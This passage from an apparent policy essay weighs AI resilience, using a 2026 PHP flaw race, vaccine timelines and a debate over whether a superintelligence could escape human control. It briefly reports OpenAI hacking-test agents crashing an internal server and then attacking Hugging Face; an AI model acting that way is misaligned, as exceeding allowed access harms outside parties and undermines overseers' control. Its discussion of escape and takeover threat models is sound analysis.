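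Organisations also have to install a fix on every computer that needs it. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) reports that the median time to install one rose from 32 days to 43. An attack that begins within a month of publication therefore reaches most organisations before they have repaired the flaw. In the study, 31% of data breaches began with an exploited flaw.

### The PHP emergency

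In October attackers and defenders raced over two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. Researchers at OpenAI and the security firms Wiz and Calif had found the flaws, which dated back to a 2012 version and could let a stranger take over a web server without a password. According to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026), Wiz said that exploiting them took a chain of steps at the edge of what human researchers could manage, and that frontier AI models had made this much easier.

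The developers had planned to publish the fixes on 22 October, but the details leaked. The timeline below combines Hacktron's *PHP2Shell* (2026) with two Czech reports from Root.cz, *Miliony pokusů o zneužití chyby PHP2Shell, úspěšné napadení zatím nikdo nepotvrdil* (2026) and its follow-up, *PHP2Shell je nyní úspěšně zneužíván v reálném prostředí* (2026).

| Date | Attackers | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
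| 17 October | Amazon's decoy servers record an attempt | No public fix |
| 20 October | Details of the flaws circulate | PHP's developers announce that fixes are coming |
| 21 October | Attempts reach hundreds of thousands within hours | Fixes come out a day early |
| 22–23 October | Attempts reach the millions | 34.4 million installations are still vulnerable |
| 26 October | First confirmed success, on a researcher's decoy servers | A related flaw still has no fix |

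Reports conflict about the first few days. IBTimes UK's *Hackers Launch Millions of Attacks as Critical PHP Flaws Threaten Websites Worldwide* (2026) cites a security firm that said it confirmed several incidents, whereas Root.cz found no confirmed success before 26 October. Either way, the mass break-ins many people feared had not happened by then.

The defenders who could protect many sites at once acted quickly. PHP's developers brought their release forward, and Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, blocked the known attacks for all its customers, including those on free plans. Individual site owners were slower, and some government, health and education sites across Europe shut down temporarily as a precaution, according to TechRadar's *PHP releases emergency fixes* (2026). That protected their data but also cut off their users, as a successful attack might have done.

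Many machines will stay vulnerable. PHP's developers issued no fix for versions 5.4 to 7.3, and some owners don't know that their equipment runs PHP at all. One scan found about 884,000 computers running PHP 8.1 or older, versions that the developers no longer support.

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts these results, but the results also count against the remedy, because defences spread through organisations slowly, held back by the same budgets, approvals and forgotten equipment as other technology. The best investments are therefore those that don't rely on each owner to act, such as automatic updates, traffic filters and money for the few people who maintain widely used free software.

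### Biological defence takes longer

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to biology. An attacker with instructions from an AI model still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to look for gaps.

Responding to a pathogen that is already spreading, though, takes much longer than fixing software. A company can copy a patch to a million computers in minutes, but it has to test a vaccine on people, manufacture it and deliver it to each person. The first Covid-19 vaccines took about 11 months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval for emergency use, which was exceptionally fast. An epidemic that began with 1,000 infections and doubled every week would reach eight billion in about 23 weeks if nothing slowed it. Real epidemics slow down as people become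 immune or stay at home, but a vaccine that took 11 months would still come too late for many people.

Biological resilience therefore depends more on preventing an attack and on defences that work against any pathogen, such as clean indoor air and stockpiled masks. These defences take years to put in place, so governments would have to begin before they saw the threat.

### Failures that nobody can learn from

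People learned to defend the internet by responding to attacks. After early computer worms did billions of dollars of damage, companies introduced better testing, faster updates and rewards for people who reported flaws. Learning this way works only if society survives each failure and can still change course, which might not be possible if a superintelligence escaped human control.

The AI Futures Project expects AI to improve itself until current estimates of its limits no longer apply. Defences built against human hackers or weaker models might then fail all at once.

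Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that research might show its true probability to be zero. They compare it to an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. The comparison supports doing research but not waiting for the results, since a sensible government would plan how to deflect the asteroid while astronomers were still measuring.

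They also argue that a company would notice a dangerous system early, because the system has to prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with major ones. A robot that stole paperclips to save time would face "immediate shutdown and redesign". OpenAI, however, resumed its hacking tests three days after its agents crashed an internal server, and slowed down only after the agents attacked Hugging Face.

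Supporters of resilience reply that it helps whichever forecast is right. Narayanan and Kapoor claim this for most, but not all, of their measures, some of which are tested in the table.

| Measure | If AI stays under control | If an AI could escape control |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing important software | Fewer successful attacks | Fewer computers for it to hijack |
| Screening DNA orders | Fewer routes to a biological weapon | Closes one route to mass killing |
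| Reporting incidents, protecting whistleblowers | Regulators learn from mistakes | Earlier warning |
| Power grids that can restart after a blackout | Faster recovery | Helps survivors, if people still control the grid |
| Giving defenders the strongest AI | They find flaws first | Puts a possibly disloyal system inside important networks |
| Publishing more open models | Less dependence on a few companies | Nobody can recall a dangerous model |

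The first four measures pass this test. The last two, open models and wide access to AI for defence, could make matters worse, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede. They recommend pursuing such measures cautiously and being ready to change course, but developers cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them.

Even the measures that pass help much more against some threats than others. Repairing half the security flaws in a country's hospitals could prevent a lot of harm from criminals. It might gain only a few days against an AI that could find new flaws faster than people could repair the old ones. Those days could matter if the escaped system were only slightly better than its opponents, as the first one probably would be. The reply is therefore right that resilience helps under either forecast, but it doesn't show that resilience could replace limits on development.

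Resilience also has to compete for money and attention. Kapoor and Narayanan say it is neglected partly because many bodies have to cooperate, since Congress must fund the work and agencies must coordinate it, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. Few voters notice a cyberattack that failed. A government could also announce a resilience plan to avoid the harder argument about slowing AI development.

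Slowing AI development and preparing society can support each other. Altman and Pachocki want an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary so that resilience can keep pace. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. If defenders had a new model two months before everyone else, and software maintainers wrote the fixes in the first two weeks, a typical organisation could install them just before attackers got the model.
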